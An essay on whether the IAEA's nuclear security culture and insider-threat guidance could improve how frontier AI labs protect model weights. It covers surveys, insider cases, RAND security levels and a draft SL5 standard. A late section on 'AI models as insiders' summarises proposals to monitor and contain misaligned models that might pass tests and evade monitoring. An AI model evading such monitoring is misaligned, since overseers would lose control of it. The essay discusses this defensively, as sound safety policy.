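# IAEA nuclear security culture as a model for security culture at AI labs

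## What is nuclear security culture, and how does it differ from safety culture?

Nuclear security culture is the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) term for the beliefs, management systems and behaviour that lead people at nuclear sites to guard against theft, sabotage and other deliberate acts. The IAEA is an intergovernmental organisation that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and publishes guidance on protecting it. The basic text on the subject is the agency's guide *Nuclear Security Culture* (2008), No. 7 in its Nuclear Security Series.

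The idea may also be useful to frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. Rivals and foreign governments would like to steal their models' weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up a model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without having trained it. Some people who want better protection for weights look to the nuclear industry, whose staff have worked under the threat of theft and sabotage for decades. The IAEA's concept concerns the habits of those staff, whereas people who cite the industry often have strong locks and strict controls in mind. The practical question is whether an AI company could adopt the same habits.

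The IAEA's *Enhancing Nuclear Security Culture in Organizations* (2021), No. 38-T in the same series, gives an example that shows why habits matter. Staff at a nuclear facility sometimes prop open an emergency exit to take smoke breaks or move equipment. The door's alarm works, but security staff have stopped responding to it because they know that authorised colleagues are working nearby and assume that one of them has set it off. An outsider now has a direct path into one of the most sensitive parts of the plant, and an insider can bypass the access controls, although no equipment has failed. The managers in the example fix the problem by changing what people do. Security staff investigate every unexpected alarm from the area, a guard stands at the door whenever it is open, and everyone is told why this matters.

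### From a principle to a treaty duty

The term "security culture" entered international rules through a short list of principles for protecting nuclear material. In June 2000, while experts were discussing whether states should revise the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, the main treaty on guarding such material, a working group proposed extracting the list from the IAEA's much longer recommendations. Security culture became Fundamental Principle F. Under it, every organisation involved in physical protection should "give due priority to the security culture" and develop and maintain it among all its staff. The agency's Board of Governors endorsed the list in September 2001, according to the IAEA's 2008 guide. The principle predates the attacks of 11 September, since the Board's paper on it is dated 15 August, but *Re-emphasizing the Human Factor in Nuclear Security*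 (Alvira, 2022) credits the attacks with giving new momentum to work on nuclear security and to talk of culture within it.

In July 2005 the parties to the convention adopted an amendment containing all twelve Fundamental Principles. It took effect only in May 2016, once enough of them had ratified it, and since then Principle F has bound the states that joined the amendment. By then, the IAEA's 2008 guide had already expanded this one-sentence principle into something managers could apply.

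States have a legal duty to ensure that organisations give security culture "due priority", but the IAEA's guides, which contain all the detail, are not binding. Each state sets its own requirements, and Alvira notes that approaches may vary considerably between countries. A government can therefore comply with Principle F without adopting the model described below.

### The layers of the model

The IAEA defines nuclear security culture as the "assembly of characteristics, attitudes and behaviour of individuals, organizations and institutions" that helps to support and enhance (later texts add "sustain") nuclear security. This definition is too broad to be much use alone, since nearly everything people do at a nuclear site might count. The layered model that accompanies it is more useful.

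The IAEA's model of security culture comes from the work of Edgar Schein, an American organisational psychologist who described the culture of any organisation as three layers. The bottom layer consists of assumptions that members take for granted and seldom discuss. Above these are espoused values, the principles that leaders say they believe in. The top layer consists of artefacts, which are whatever a visitor could observe, such as documents, equipment and the way people go about their work. Schein thought that the assumptions were the essence of a culture, and that someone who understood them could easily make sense of the other layers. The IAEA took up his scheme for safety culture in the 1990s, after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and then adapted it for security. *Self-assessment of Nuclear Security Culture in Facilities and Activities* (2017), No. 28-T in the IAEA Nuclear Security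 Series, explains that the IAEA divided the artefacts into three groups, which gives five elements in all.

Nuclear security culture rests on the beliefs that a credible threat exists, from insiders as well as outsiders, and that nuclear security is important. These beliefs are hard to maintain at a site that has never had a security incident, and the IAEA lists the absence of security crises among the root causes of complacency.

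Five principles to guide decisions come next: motivation, leadership, commitment and responsibility, professionalism and competence, and learning and improvement. Any organisation could profess these principles, so their effect depends largely on whether staff see their leaders act on them.

The third element consists of seventeen management systems, including clear roles, training, checks on trustworthiness, contingency plans and record keeping. The IAEA counts only two of the seventeen, a visible security policy and information security, as having features unique to nuclear security. Most of the others overlap with what any well-run organisation does, and little in them depends on the presence of nuclear material.

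The last two elements are the behaviour of leaders and the behaviour of personnel. The model has eight headings for leaders, such as how they use their authority, make decisions and involve staff. It has five for personnel: professional conduct, personal accountability, adherence to procedures, teamwork and cooperation, and vigilance. These thirteen headings and the seventeen systems make up the model's thirty "characteristics". The other layers of the model are there to produce good behaviour by personnel.

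The IAEA attaches indicators to each characteristic, which are short statements that someone at the site can check. Some concern authority within the organisation. Under the 2008 guide, managers must appoint one person responsible for nuclear security, who has enough authority, autonomy and resources for the job and reports to the top manager or a suitable senior one. Other indicators concern everyday practice. Top managers visit the security posts, including on back shifts and at weekends. Annual appraisals have a section on security. People warn a colleague who is about to do something that could harm security, even when doing so isn't part of their job. Leaders do not use their rank to get round the rules. This matters because, as the IAEA observes, a tradition of letting senior people and important visitors skip inconvenient checks can teach everyone else that the checks do not matter.

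The best-known indicator is that when something goes wrong, people should ask "What went wrong?" and not "Who was wrong?", with the aim of improving rather than blaming. The same list also includes "visible sanctions" to encourage people to follow procedures. The two are in tension because an employee who expects punishment has a reason to keep quiet. The IAEA addresses this by having managers apply lighter sanctions to people who report their own violations and enforce a ban on retaliation against anyone who raises a concern. Whether staff trust these protections presumably depends on how the last person who relied on them was treated.

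The IAEA acknowledges in its 2008 guide that a culture is hard to impose or cultivate, though role models, training and reinforcement can foster one. By 2017 it was advising managers to start with a specific problem, never with the idea of changing the culture. Once they have identified the problem, they should ask whether the existing culture helps or hinders them in solving it.

### Safety culture beside security culture

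Safety culture is the older idea and is concerned with accidents. It consists of the characteristics and attitudes through which an organisation treats safety as an overriding priority and gives safety issues the attention their significance warrants. Security culture has the same ultimate purpose of limiting the risk from radioactive material, and the IAEA bases both on much the same virtues: a questioning attitude, a rigorous and prudent approach, and open two-way communication. In both, people are supposed to report anything odd they notice.

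Safety and security cultures differ in how they handle a report of a problem. In a safety culture, people share the information openly because other plants may have the same fault. In a security culture, they respond at once but share what they know only with authorised people whose work requires it, because security staff face an opponent. Publishing the details of a defective valve helps every operator who has that valve, but publishing the details of a defective alarm may also help someone who wants to get past it.

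"Need to know" restricts who may receive information, but staff still have a duty to report security concerns. The IAEA wants managers to encourage staff to bring anything that could affect security to the security team, "rather than keeping the information to themselves". It also wants dissenting views on security to be heard, and any member of staff to have a way to take a concern to senior managers or to the regulator. "Need to know" is easily misread as an instruction to say nothing, and an organisation that makes this mistake will stop receiving these reports.

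The demands of safety and security culture sometimes conflict. For example, safety staff want an emergency exit to open easily, while security staff want to be alerted whenever it opens. The IAEA says senior management must have the authority to settle conflicts between safety, security and operations, taking the overall risk into account. Regulators also distinguish the two concepts differently. The IAEA treats them as complementary parts of one organisational culture, while the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes a safety culture that includes security issues.

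One reason to give security culture its own name is that people view security differently from safety. According to the IAEA, most nuclear workers now regard safety as their own business, but they are divided on security. Assessors can expect to find some employees who feel accountable for security and some who look for sensible ways to make the rules work, along with others who merely comply, do not care, or regard security as unnecessary or even harmful. Staff without security duties may also think it is somebody else's responsibility. A site can therefore have a poor security culture despite an excellent safety culture, and a manager who measured only safety culture would miss the problem.

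### How a site assesses itself

No. 28-T sets out the IAEA's method for self-assessing nuclear security culture. An ordinary audit concentrates on technical matters, such as whether equipment and paperwork are in order, while a culture self-assessment is meant to explain why people behave as they do. The IAEA warns that the results of a self-assessment will rarely point directly to a technical fix.

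The assessment has six stages. Senior managers first announce it and set up a team from different departments, ideally including someone who has already assessed safety culture. The team draws up a plan, collects data, and then analyses and combines the results. In the fifth stage it sorts its findings by colour: green for strengths, yellow for gaps that need work, and red for serious problems. Last, it discusses the findings with management and staff and submits a report, which management uses to develop an action plan. Taking part is voluntary and answers are confidential, since people will not be frank otherwise.

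The IAEA recommends combining four methods of collecting data, because each has a known weakness. Surveys reach many people cheaply but don't allow follow-up questions. Interviewers can ask them and learn more, if they win people's trust. Reviews of documents, including reports of past incidents, show how managers intended things to work. Observers see what actually happens, though people behave differently when someone is watching.

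For the survey, the team picks a topic, such as adherence to procedures, and turns 25 to 35 indicators into first-person statements like "If I discover discrepancies, I promptly report them." Perhaps 40 to 50 per cent of the main workforce, including contractors, then rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Each statement's score is its average rating, excluding "not applicable" answers. A score below 4 is red, 4 to 5 is yellow, and above 5 is green.

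An average score can hide disagreement. If 50 of 100 respondents mark a statement 7 and the other 50 mark it 2, the average is 4.5, a mild yellow, even though half of them see a serious problem and the other half see none. The IAEA therefore tells teams to look for subgroups behind each score. Bias in the answers is harder to correct. The IAEA recommends that all statements be positive, but people tend to agree with statements in a questionnaire, and few employees will write down that they do not report problems. Survey scores are therefore likely to make the organisation look better than it is, which is a good reason to follow them up with interviews.

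One of the IAEA's case studies shows how the follow-up works. Many respondents in an organisation disagree with the statement that security is a clearly recognised value there. The team begins with a long list of possible causes: poor communication, too little coverage of security in training, a small budget, and promotions that take no account of security. It then checks these against interviews, documents and talks with managers, and finds that two apply. Messages from management are not reaching all groups of staff, and people have noticed that attention to security does not help their careers. A technical audit would have been unlikely to find either problem.

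Staff who assess their own organisation know it well and have a stake in improving it, but the IAEA acknowledges that they also have biases. It suggests using outside experts for the first few rounds, though it expects self-assessment to remain the usual choice because so much of the material is confidential.

### Does it work?

The case for security culture starts from failures, and one of the most embarrassing happened at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in July 2012. Three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at night and painted slogans on the outer wall of the building where the United States stores highly enriched uranium, which is used in nuclear weapons. The site had fences, sensors, cameras and armed guards, but people had let these protections weaken. The guards had grown used to false alarms, a camera that would have helped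 them had been out of order for months, and the response was slow.

Alvira reports that Christopher Hobbs and Matthew Moran, of King's College London, use Y-12 as one of three case studies of human failure, alongside Wilmington in the United States (1979) and Koeberg in South Africa (1982). These cases show that careless habits can defeat expensive equipment, but not that a culture programme would have prevented the failures. The researchers chose the cases because people had failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often sites with bad habits avoid such failures.

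Between July 2017 and April 2018, Hobbs and Moran also carried out 43 interviews with staff of organisations under the UK's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority. The Authority, the public body responsible for cleaning up old nuclear sites, paid for the study. The interviewees worked at power plants, facilities that hold the most sensitive categories of material, and stores for low-level waste. King's College London's *Strengthening Global Nuclear Security* lists the recurring problems: a climate of secrecy around security, a gap between the actual threat and how different occupational groups perceived it, and leadership practices that unintentionally caused security problems.

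The finding about threats bears most directly on the IAEA's model, in which all other parts of security culture depend on the belief that a credible threat exists. Alvira reports that employees in technical, operational and managerial jobs had a far more abstract idea of the threat than the security staff did, especially of the threat from insiders. The belief was therefore weakest outside the security department. Secrecy may be part of the reason. If only those with a need to know hear about incidents, everyone else has little reason to think that incidents occur, and a rule that is part of security culture would then weaken the belief that the culture depends on. The interviews do not prove this link, but the remedies that Hobbs and Moran propose fit it well: more sharing of information about incidents, training workshops, and managers who ask employees at every level for ideas instead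 of handing down rules.

The study's effects are less certain. The Decommissioning Authority passed the report to the 14 companies and subsidiaries in its estate, introduced new training and policies, and adopted the interview method for later assessments. King's College London concludes that these steps strengthened security culture at those companies, but it does so in a document written to demonstrate the impact of its own research, and its evidence is mostly letters from officials.

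A direct test would compare many sites' culture scores with their later records of breaches or inspection findings. The interviews were not designed for that. The IAEA states the benefit as an expectation. Its 2021 guide says that people at sites with a strong security culture "might be more vigilant" and have fewer inspection findings, and that their vigilance should make them less likely to commit malicious acts, but it gives no figures for either claim. The World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS), through which practitioners share good practice, drew on workshops and the experience of managers and regulators for its own guide, *Nuclear Security Culture*. Even on the more modest question of what obstacles companies meet when they set up a culture programme, Hobbs, Salisbury and colleagues (2021), in *Nuclear Security Culture*, found "only very limited studies".

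The IAEA's method also makes the direct test difficult. Each organisation selects and adapts its own indicators, so a 5.2 at one site and a 4.6 at another may not measure the same thing. Much of what the assessors learn is confidential. Thefts and break-ins are also so rare that even a very good programme could run for years without visibly reducing their number. Small lapses, such as doors left open, visitor passes not returned and alarms that nobody checks, are far more common, so an organisation would learn more from counting them before and after it changed its habits than from counting thefts and break-ins.

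## What can AI labs learn from how nuclear sites guard against insiders?

Fences and guards do little to stop someone who works inside them. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, report that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. The other thefts involved loose material that nobody noticed was missing at the time, so Bunn and Sagan see every reason to think that insiders were responsible for those too.

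An AI lab should apply this finding with some care. A thief has to carry plutonium out of a guarded building, which is very hard without inside help. Model weights are files, and a skilled hacker may be able to copy them from another country. Insiders may therefore account for a smaller share of AI thefts than of nuclear ones. They could still make a hacker's job much easier, and some of what a lab wants to keep secret, such as a new training method, is in its employees' heads.

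### Access, authority and knowledge

The IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020), No. 8-G (Rev. 1) in the Nuclear Security Series, is the main international guidance on insider threats at nuclear sites. It defines an insider as anyone with authorised access to a site, its material or its sensitive information who could commit or help with a malicious act. The definition covers people of any rank, as well as contractors, equipment vendors, emergency crews and visiting inspectors.

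Insiders have up to three advantages over outsiders. They may have access to buildings, equipment and computer systems, sometimes from home. They may have authority to carry out operations and perhaps to give orders. They may also know how the site works, and perhaps how to get around its protections. Even one advantage can be enough to do harm, as in the IAEA's example of a manager at headquarters who can rarely enter the plant but could issue a false order for delivery to an outside address.

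Insiders can also choose when to act, or spread a theft over time. Someone who repeatedly takes less nuclear material than the measuring equipment can detect may eventually have a dangerous amount. The IAEA calls this protracted theft.

The IAEA lists money, ideology, revenge, ego and coercion as insiders' motives, alone or in combination. Unwitting insiders have no motive, but one might click a link in a fake email and let an attacker in. A passive insider knowingly supplies information but does nothing more. An active insider takes part, for example by opening a door, ignoring an alarm or stealing the material, and may or may not be willing to use violence. The IAEA expects passive insiders and non-violent active insiders to stop if they think they are likely to be identified. Most thieves at an AI lab would presumably belong to these two groups, so reliable records of who did what should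 deter many of them.

Two cases of sabotage show how much damage an insider can do. In 1982 Rodney Wilkinson, who was working with the African National Congress, set off explosives on the steel head of a reactor vessel at South Africa's Koeberg nuclear power station, which had not yet started operating. In August 2014 somebody at the Doel plant in Belgium drained the lubricating oil from a turbine, which badly damaged it and kept the reactor shut for about four months. Investigators never publicly identified the culprit. The IAEA warns that a site that does not catch insiders in the act may struggle to identify them later among everyone else with access.

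### Prevention and protection

The IAEA divides its advice into preventive measures, which reduce the number of potential culprits and their opportunities, and protective measures, which deal with a malicious act once it has begun.

Prevention starts before hiring, when the employer confirms applicants' identities and qualifications and assesses their trustworthiness, looking for such things as heavy debts, addiction or a desire for revenge. National law may limit these checks. The IAEA wants employers to repeat the assessment during employment, since people's circumstances change. Some staff, such as network administrators, should face more frequent and thorough checks than others, such as people in human resources. Employers may also offer help to staff with financial, medical or psychological problems, which can remove a motive before anyone acts on it.

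Besides vetting staff, sites divide up physical areas, duties, working hours and information, so that no single person is likely to have everything needed for a malicious act. An insider who tries to get the rest must step outside their normal work, which gives colleagues a better chance of noticing. When people leave, the site cancels their access and changes the relevant passwords and encryption keys.

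Protective measures begin with detection. Sites record every attempt to enter a sensitive area or computer system, search people and vehicles, and look for unusual patterns in network traffic. They may also set up decoys, such as attractive files that contain nothing sensitive, and watch who tries to open them. The IAEA advises investigators to examine all these signals together, because signals that seem trivial separately may together reveal a malicious act.

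At nuclear sites, locks and other barriers delay an insider while someone responds, but this works less well for computers. The IAEA acknowledges that a person with privileged access may be able to compromise several physically separate systems remotely and at the same time, and that delays may not stop someone who already has valid credentials. For computer systems, it therefore emphasizes prevention and, even more, detection and response. AI labs should do the same, since most of what they need to protect is on computers.

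The two-person rule requires two authorised people to take part in a sensitive action. At a nuclear site, both people need a clear view of each other and of the material, enough training to recognise when the other does something wrong, and a way to report it in time. The IAEA also tells managers to rotate the pairs where possible, because long friendship makes people complacent.

### The mistakes that undo these measures

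Bunn and Sagan collected failures from beyond the nuclear industry, drawing on intelligence agencies, armed forces, political leaders' bodyguards, banks, casinos and drug manufacturers. They drew ten lessons from these failures, each warning against a common mistake.

One mistake is to think that insiders are a problem only for other organisations. Organisations that regard their staff as an elite, as many AI labs do, make it most easily. In 1984, after the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi had ordered an assault on Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple, officials suggested moving Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her compound. She refused, because removing people of one community from her house would undermine her claim to be secular. Two Sikh guards, one of them her personal favourite, killed her that October. She had a serious reason not to judge people by their religion, so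 the case offers no easy lesson for an employer who wants to be both fair and safe.

Another mistake is to rely on background checks. Leonid Smirnov was a trusted, long-serving employee of a Russian nuclear facility when he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. Checks on new recruits cannot find a motive that develops later, and they cannot prevent coercion. Northern Bank in Northern Ireland applied the two-person rule by requiring two managers to open the vault together. In 2004 thieves held the families of two managers hostage and escaped with £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one manager with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him.

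Organisations also miss obvious warnings. Sharif Mobley worked at five US nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008 and told fellow union members to "look out" if a holy war came. Apparently none of them reported it, although the rules required them to. He was later arrested in Yemen on suspicion of involvement in al-Qaeda. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage in which 97 per cent of the insiders had already worried supervisors or colleagues. In 92 per cent of the cases, the sabotage followed a bad experience at work, such as a dismissal, dispute or demotion.

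These percentages are of limited use for prediction because the study began with people who had committed sabotage. Many harmless employees also worry their colleagues or lose an argument with their boss. Suppose that one employee in ten behaves worryingly at some point and one in ten thousand becomes a saboteur. Even if every saboteur behaves worryingly first, only about one worrying employee in a thousand is dangerous. A manager should therefore treat most reports as a reason to ask questions or offer help. Bunn and Sagan recommend complaint procedures that lead to action, recognition for good work and a firm response to bullying bosses, all of which are fairly cheap.

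Their other examples concern rules that people bend for convenience. At a Russian institute in the mid-2000s, staff leaving the vault for weapons-grade material passed through an American radiation detector and a less sensitive Russian one. Work in the building next door set off the American detector every Thursday, so staff switched it off that day, and anyone who worked there would have known that Thursday was the best day for a theft.

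### An infrastructure engineer at an AI lab

The three insider advantages the IAEA identifies offer a simple way to examine a job at an AI lab, such as that of an infrastructure engineer who maintains the computers that train and run the lab's models. The table shows what such an engineer might be able to do and which nuclear measures would apply.

| Advantage | What the engineer can do | Matching measure |
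|---|---|---|
| Access | Log in to the storage that holds the weights, perhaps from home | Allow access only for a current task, end it with the task, and block remote logins to the most sensitive systems |
| Access | Copy files to another machine | Record how much each person copies, and add up the totals over months |
| Authority | Create accounts and approve other people's requests for access | Apply the two-person rule, and have a separate team review the approvals |
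| Knowledge | Avoid transfers that would trigger an alert | Let another team run the alerts and keep their settings to itself, and plant decoy files |

AI labs can detect protracted theft by tracking monthly transfer totals. An engineer who knows that the system flags any transfer above a certain size can split the weights into smaller pieces, but each piece still counts toward the monthly total.

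The two-person rule is harder to transfer. In software, it usually means a second engineer approves a request on a screen. If that engineer is busy and approves dozens of requests a day without reading them, the second approval is recorded but adds no protection. To meet the IAEA's standard, the second person would have to understand the command, see what it actually does and have time to stop it. This takes skilled people away from other work, so a lab would probably reserve the rule for a few actions, such as copying weights out of secure storage or turning off the logs.

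Labs also need rules for emergencies. When a training run fails at three in the morning, the lab will want one engineer to fix it quickly, but the IAEA warns that an insider might create an emergency as cover for something else. The lab could grant emergency access for a short time and have another team review every use of it the next day.

### Cases at AI companies

The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, reported in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* that he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described the chips, networking equipment and software behind the supercomputers Google uses to train its AI models. Meanwhile, he discussed becoming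 chief technology officer of one Chinese company and was founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024, and a later indictment extended the charges to seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. A jury convicted him on all fourteen in January 2026. In August, the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood and each carried up to ten years in prison, but Ding was sentenced to one year less a day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution,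 according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, MLex reported in *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but it went undiscovered for a long time. In the 2024 indictment, prosecutors alleged that Google noticed a smaller upload in December 2023 and questioned Ding, who said he wanted evidence of his own work and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google found the earlier uploads only after learning that he had appeared at a conference in Beijing as the head of a start-up. Its security footage then showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at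 a Google building while Ding was in China. The IAEA wants investigators to put together separate signals like an upload, a misused badge and an outside job.

In a more recent civil case, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025, alleging that he copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. The complaint is only xAI's account. In both cases, the alleged copying came before the employee left, so cancelling their access on the last day would have been too late. A lab also needs to check what departing staff copied in the preceding months.

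### Foreign staff, clearances and trust

AI labs would lose many top researchers if they hired fewer foreigners, as some people would recommend because Ding is a Chinese national. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, estimated that people with a first degree from China made up 38 per cent of top AI researchers at US institutions in 2022, compared with 37 per cent whose first degree was from the United States. Requiring government security clearances would have a similar effect, since the United States generally reserves them for citizens and a top-secret investigation can take many months. A private company may also break the law if it selects staff by national origin.

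Nationality is also a poor substitute for what the IAEA tells employers to look for. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow from inside the FBI, was an American with a senior job in counterintelligence, and he searched the bureau's database to see whether anyone suspected him. Investigators can also suspect the wrong person or allege more than the evidence supports. US prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, with stealing nuclear weapons designs, allegedly for China. They never proved this in court, and the judge apologised to him for his treatment.

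Labs can't ignore the risk that foreign governments may put pressure on employees whose relatives live within their reach. The IAEA's approach is to encourage staff to report intimidation of themselves or their families. Employees will do so only if they expect their employer to help them rather than fire them.

Limiting access protects against insiders better than selecting staff by nationality, because the limits apply to everybody. The US National Security Agency (NSA) turned to such limits after Edward Snowden, a contractor with a top-secret clearance, took a huge number of classified files in 2013. Its director announced a two-person rule for system administrators handling sensitive data, and a plan to replace about 90 per cent of those administrators with automated systems. Neither measure depended on guessing who might be disloyal. But in 2016 the Pentagon's inspector general found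 that the NSA had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access and did not consistently lock its server racks. An AI lab has far less experience of secrecy than the NSA, so it should expect similar trouble and check that its own limits work.

Monitoring can also make employees feel that their company treats them as suspects, and they may become resentful. Bunn and Sagan observe that disgruntled people are more likely to become a threat and less likely to report anything odd. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, says he had warned its board about weak protection against foreign spies and that the human resources department told him such worries were racist. OpenAI said it dismissed him over a leak, not because of his security concerns. Whichever account is right, colleagues who heard his version could easily have concluded that raising such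 concerns was risky.

A lab can reduce the damage by telling staff what it monitors and why, and by watching sensitive systems more closely than people's private lives. It can also drop rules that achieve nothing. Bunn and Sagan quote one security specialist's estimate that at least 30 per cent of the security rules in any large organisation are pointless or harmful. That figure is a guess, but employees who meet enough pointless rules tend to stop following the useful ones too.

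### AI models as insiders

Some researchers now apply ideas about insider threats to AI models, which companies increasingly trust with access to their internal systems. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and argue that "entity" could replace "person". Limits on access carry over best, since a model, like an employee, can accumulate permissions it no longer needs. Tests before deployment can partly replace vetting, although a model has no debts or work history to check. Measures aimed at human motives carry over badly, because good pay will not make a model loyal and nobody knows how to hold a model accountable. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memorandum from the safety organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) go further and call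 the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by people. Given those differences, this claim is too strong, but their advice to the US government does not depend on it. They want agencies to test models under hostile conditions, monitor them continuously and add controls in case a dangerous model passes the tests and evades the monitoring. They also call for clear procedures to contain a misbehaving model quickly and withdraw its access. It is uncertain how well any of this will work, and Martin and Mercer call the evidence on both human and AI insiders "flimsy".

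## What would nuclear-grade security for AI model weights require?

"Nuclear-grade" security for AI has no official definition. People who call for it, or for "military-grade" security, usually mean that a lab should be able to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing its model weights. Most want guarded buildings, special hardware and secrecy, and few say much about staff habits.

### What the advocates want

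Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for this level of security in 2024, after OpenAI had dismissed him. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays, he wrote that AI labs were little better protected than ordinary start-ups. He wanted data centres cut off from outside networks, with guards and fortifications to match those of the most secure military bases. Researchers would work in SCIFs, the sealed rooms where US officials handle secret intelligence, and would hold security clearances and undergo regular integrity tests and constant monitoring. He argued that only the government could make this possible. He cited a security expert who thought that even after a crash programme by the labs, China could probably steal the weights if it made them its first priority.

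Many of the weaknesses Aschenbrenner described were bad habits. Staff talked about research at San Francisco parties, kept material on easily hacked online services, and left their work visible through office windows. But his remedies are nearly all controls, and working in a SCIF doesn't prevent a researcher from talking about the work at a party.

In a 2024 report for the State Department, Gladstone AI, a US company that advises the government on AI risks, called for legal limits on the computing power companies could use to train a model. Its second report, in April 2025, described how vulnerable the labs were. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) repeats some of its findings: attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre, Chinese components that might give Beijing access, and a method of working out a small model's design from the power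 its hardware uses.

Arnold, a political scientist writing for the defence website War on the Rocks, wants the rules to depend on how dangerous a model is. For the riskiest models, he proposes government-audited data centres, federal clearances for staff, and a classification system that treats the models and the methods behind them as state secrets. He also asks for continuous security training and the "cultivation of a security-first culture". This is the closest any of these advocates comes to the IAEA's idea, but it is only one item in a list, and he doesn't explain how a lab would build such a culture.

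Scholars who draw lessons for AI from nuclear history have also mostly overlooked security culture. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 such works and sorts them into four groups: the early years of a new technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. The usual lessons concern arms races, deterrence, the failed Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, and whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI". Some authors would control advanced chips as governments control uranium. Safety culture comes up in the last group, among authors who want AI developers to prevent accidents, but security culture does not come up at all. Hatz's method may explain part of the gap, since the search terms she gives as examples include "arms control" and "nonproliferation" but not "nuclear security".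 But she also followed up reference lists, so she would probably have found a large literature on security culture if there were one.

### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the US research institute RAND, sets out a scale of security levels. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a lab could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
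|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state-level hackers on a routine operation | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

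In the nuclear industry, each country's authorities similarly write a design basis threat, the official description of the attackers that a nuclear site must be able to resist. But the NRC does not require the owners of American power reactors to defend them against a foreign enemy of the United States, because that is the government's job. A private lab that tried to reach SL5 alone would therefore take on more than a civilian nuclear operator does. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* instead proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings, so that the government and industry could protect models at SL5 if this became strategically important.

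### A draft standard for the top level

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to set out what SL5 involves. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that drew on security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data-centre companies. The first draft came out in March 2026. The web edition (SL5 Task Force, 2026), updated on 4 June, adds 43 controls to a catalogue of security controls that the US government already publishes. The draft focuses on measures that take years to prepare, so that by 2028 or 2029 a lab could move to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

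The weights would stay in "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single site. Only software that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed could run there, so a researcher could not log in and try out a few lines of code. Researchers would do their ordinary work on a larger surrounding network, which would also have no connection to the internet.

All this equipment would sit in "Red Zones", designed to the US intelligence community's rules for SCIFs. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, with no windows unless safety codes require them. People enter through two interlocking doors that stop anyone from slipping in behind a colleague, and they may not bring in wireless devices. Spies can recover information from the radio waves that electronics give off, so the racks in the enclaves need shielding that weakens these signals by 100 decibels, or a factor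 of ten billion in power.

The draft also requires AI chips to prevent the host computer from reading their memory, encrypt the data they exchange, and run only signed code. A lab can't add these features later, so it has to persuade chip-makers to include them while the chip is still being designed. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host's processor for part of this protection, and that commercial suppliers don't plan for physical attacks.

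The lab gives every job one of five sensitivity levels. It rescreens people at the lowest level every 18 months and those at the highest every 13. Employees at the third level and above must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and they must go in pairs.

An employee could follow all these rules and still ignore an alarm or keep quiet about a colleague's odd behaviour. The draft includes a programme against insider threats, but nothing like the IAEA's indicators for everyday behaviour. Thiergart and colleagues left many ordinary controls for later versions because they wanted to start with the work that takes longest. Culture is also slow to change, so it should have been near the top of their list. A lab with shielded rooms ready could move its machines into them in six months, but its researchers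 would still have the habits of an open office.

### What experts still dispute

Thiergart and colleagues list questions on which experts disagree or lack information. One is whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to stop a determined state, or needs the government's help. Aschenbrenner was sure it needs that help. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to work with willing AI companies, and listed "assisting with personnel vetting" among the forms of support. The Task Force also has no settled way to screen foreign staff to an equivalent standard, and it does not know how much employee monitoring California and Illinois privacy laws will allow.

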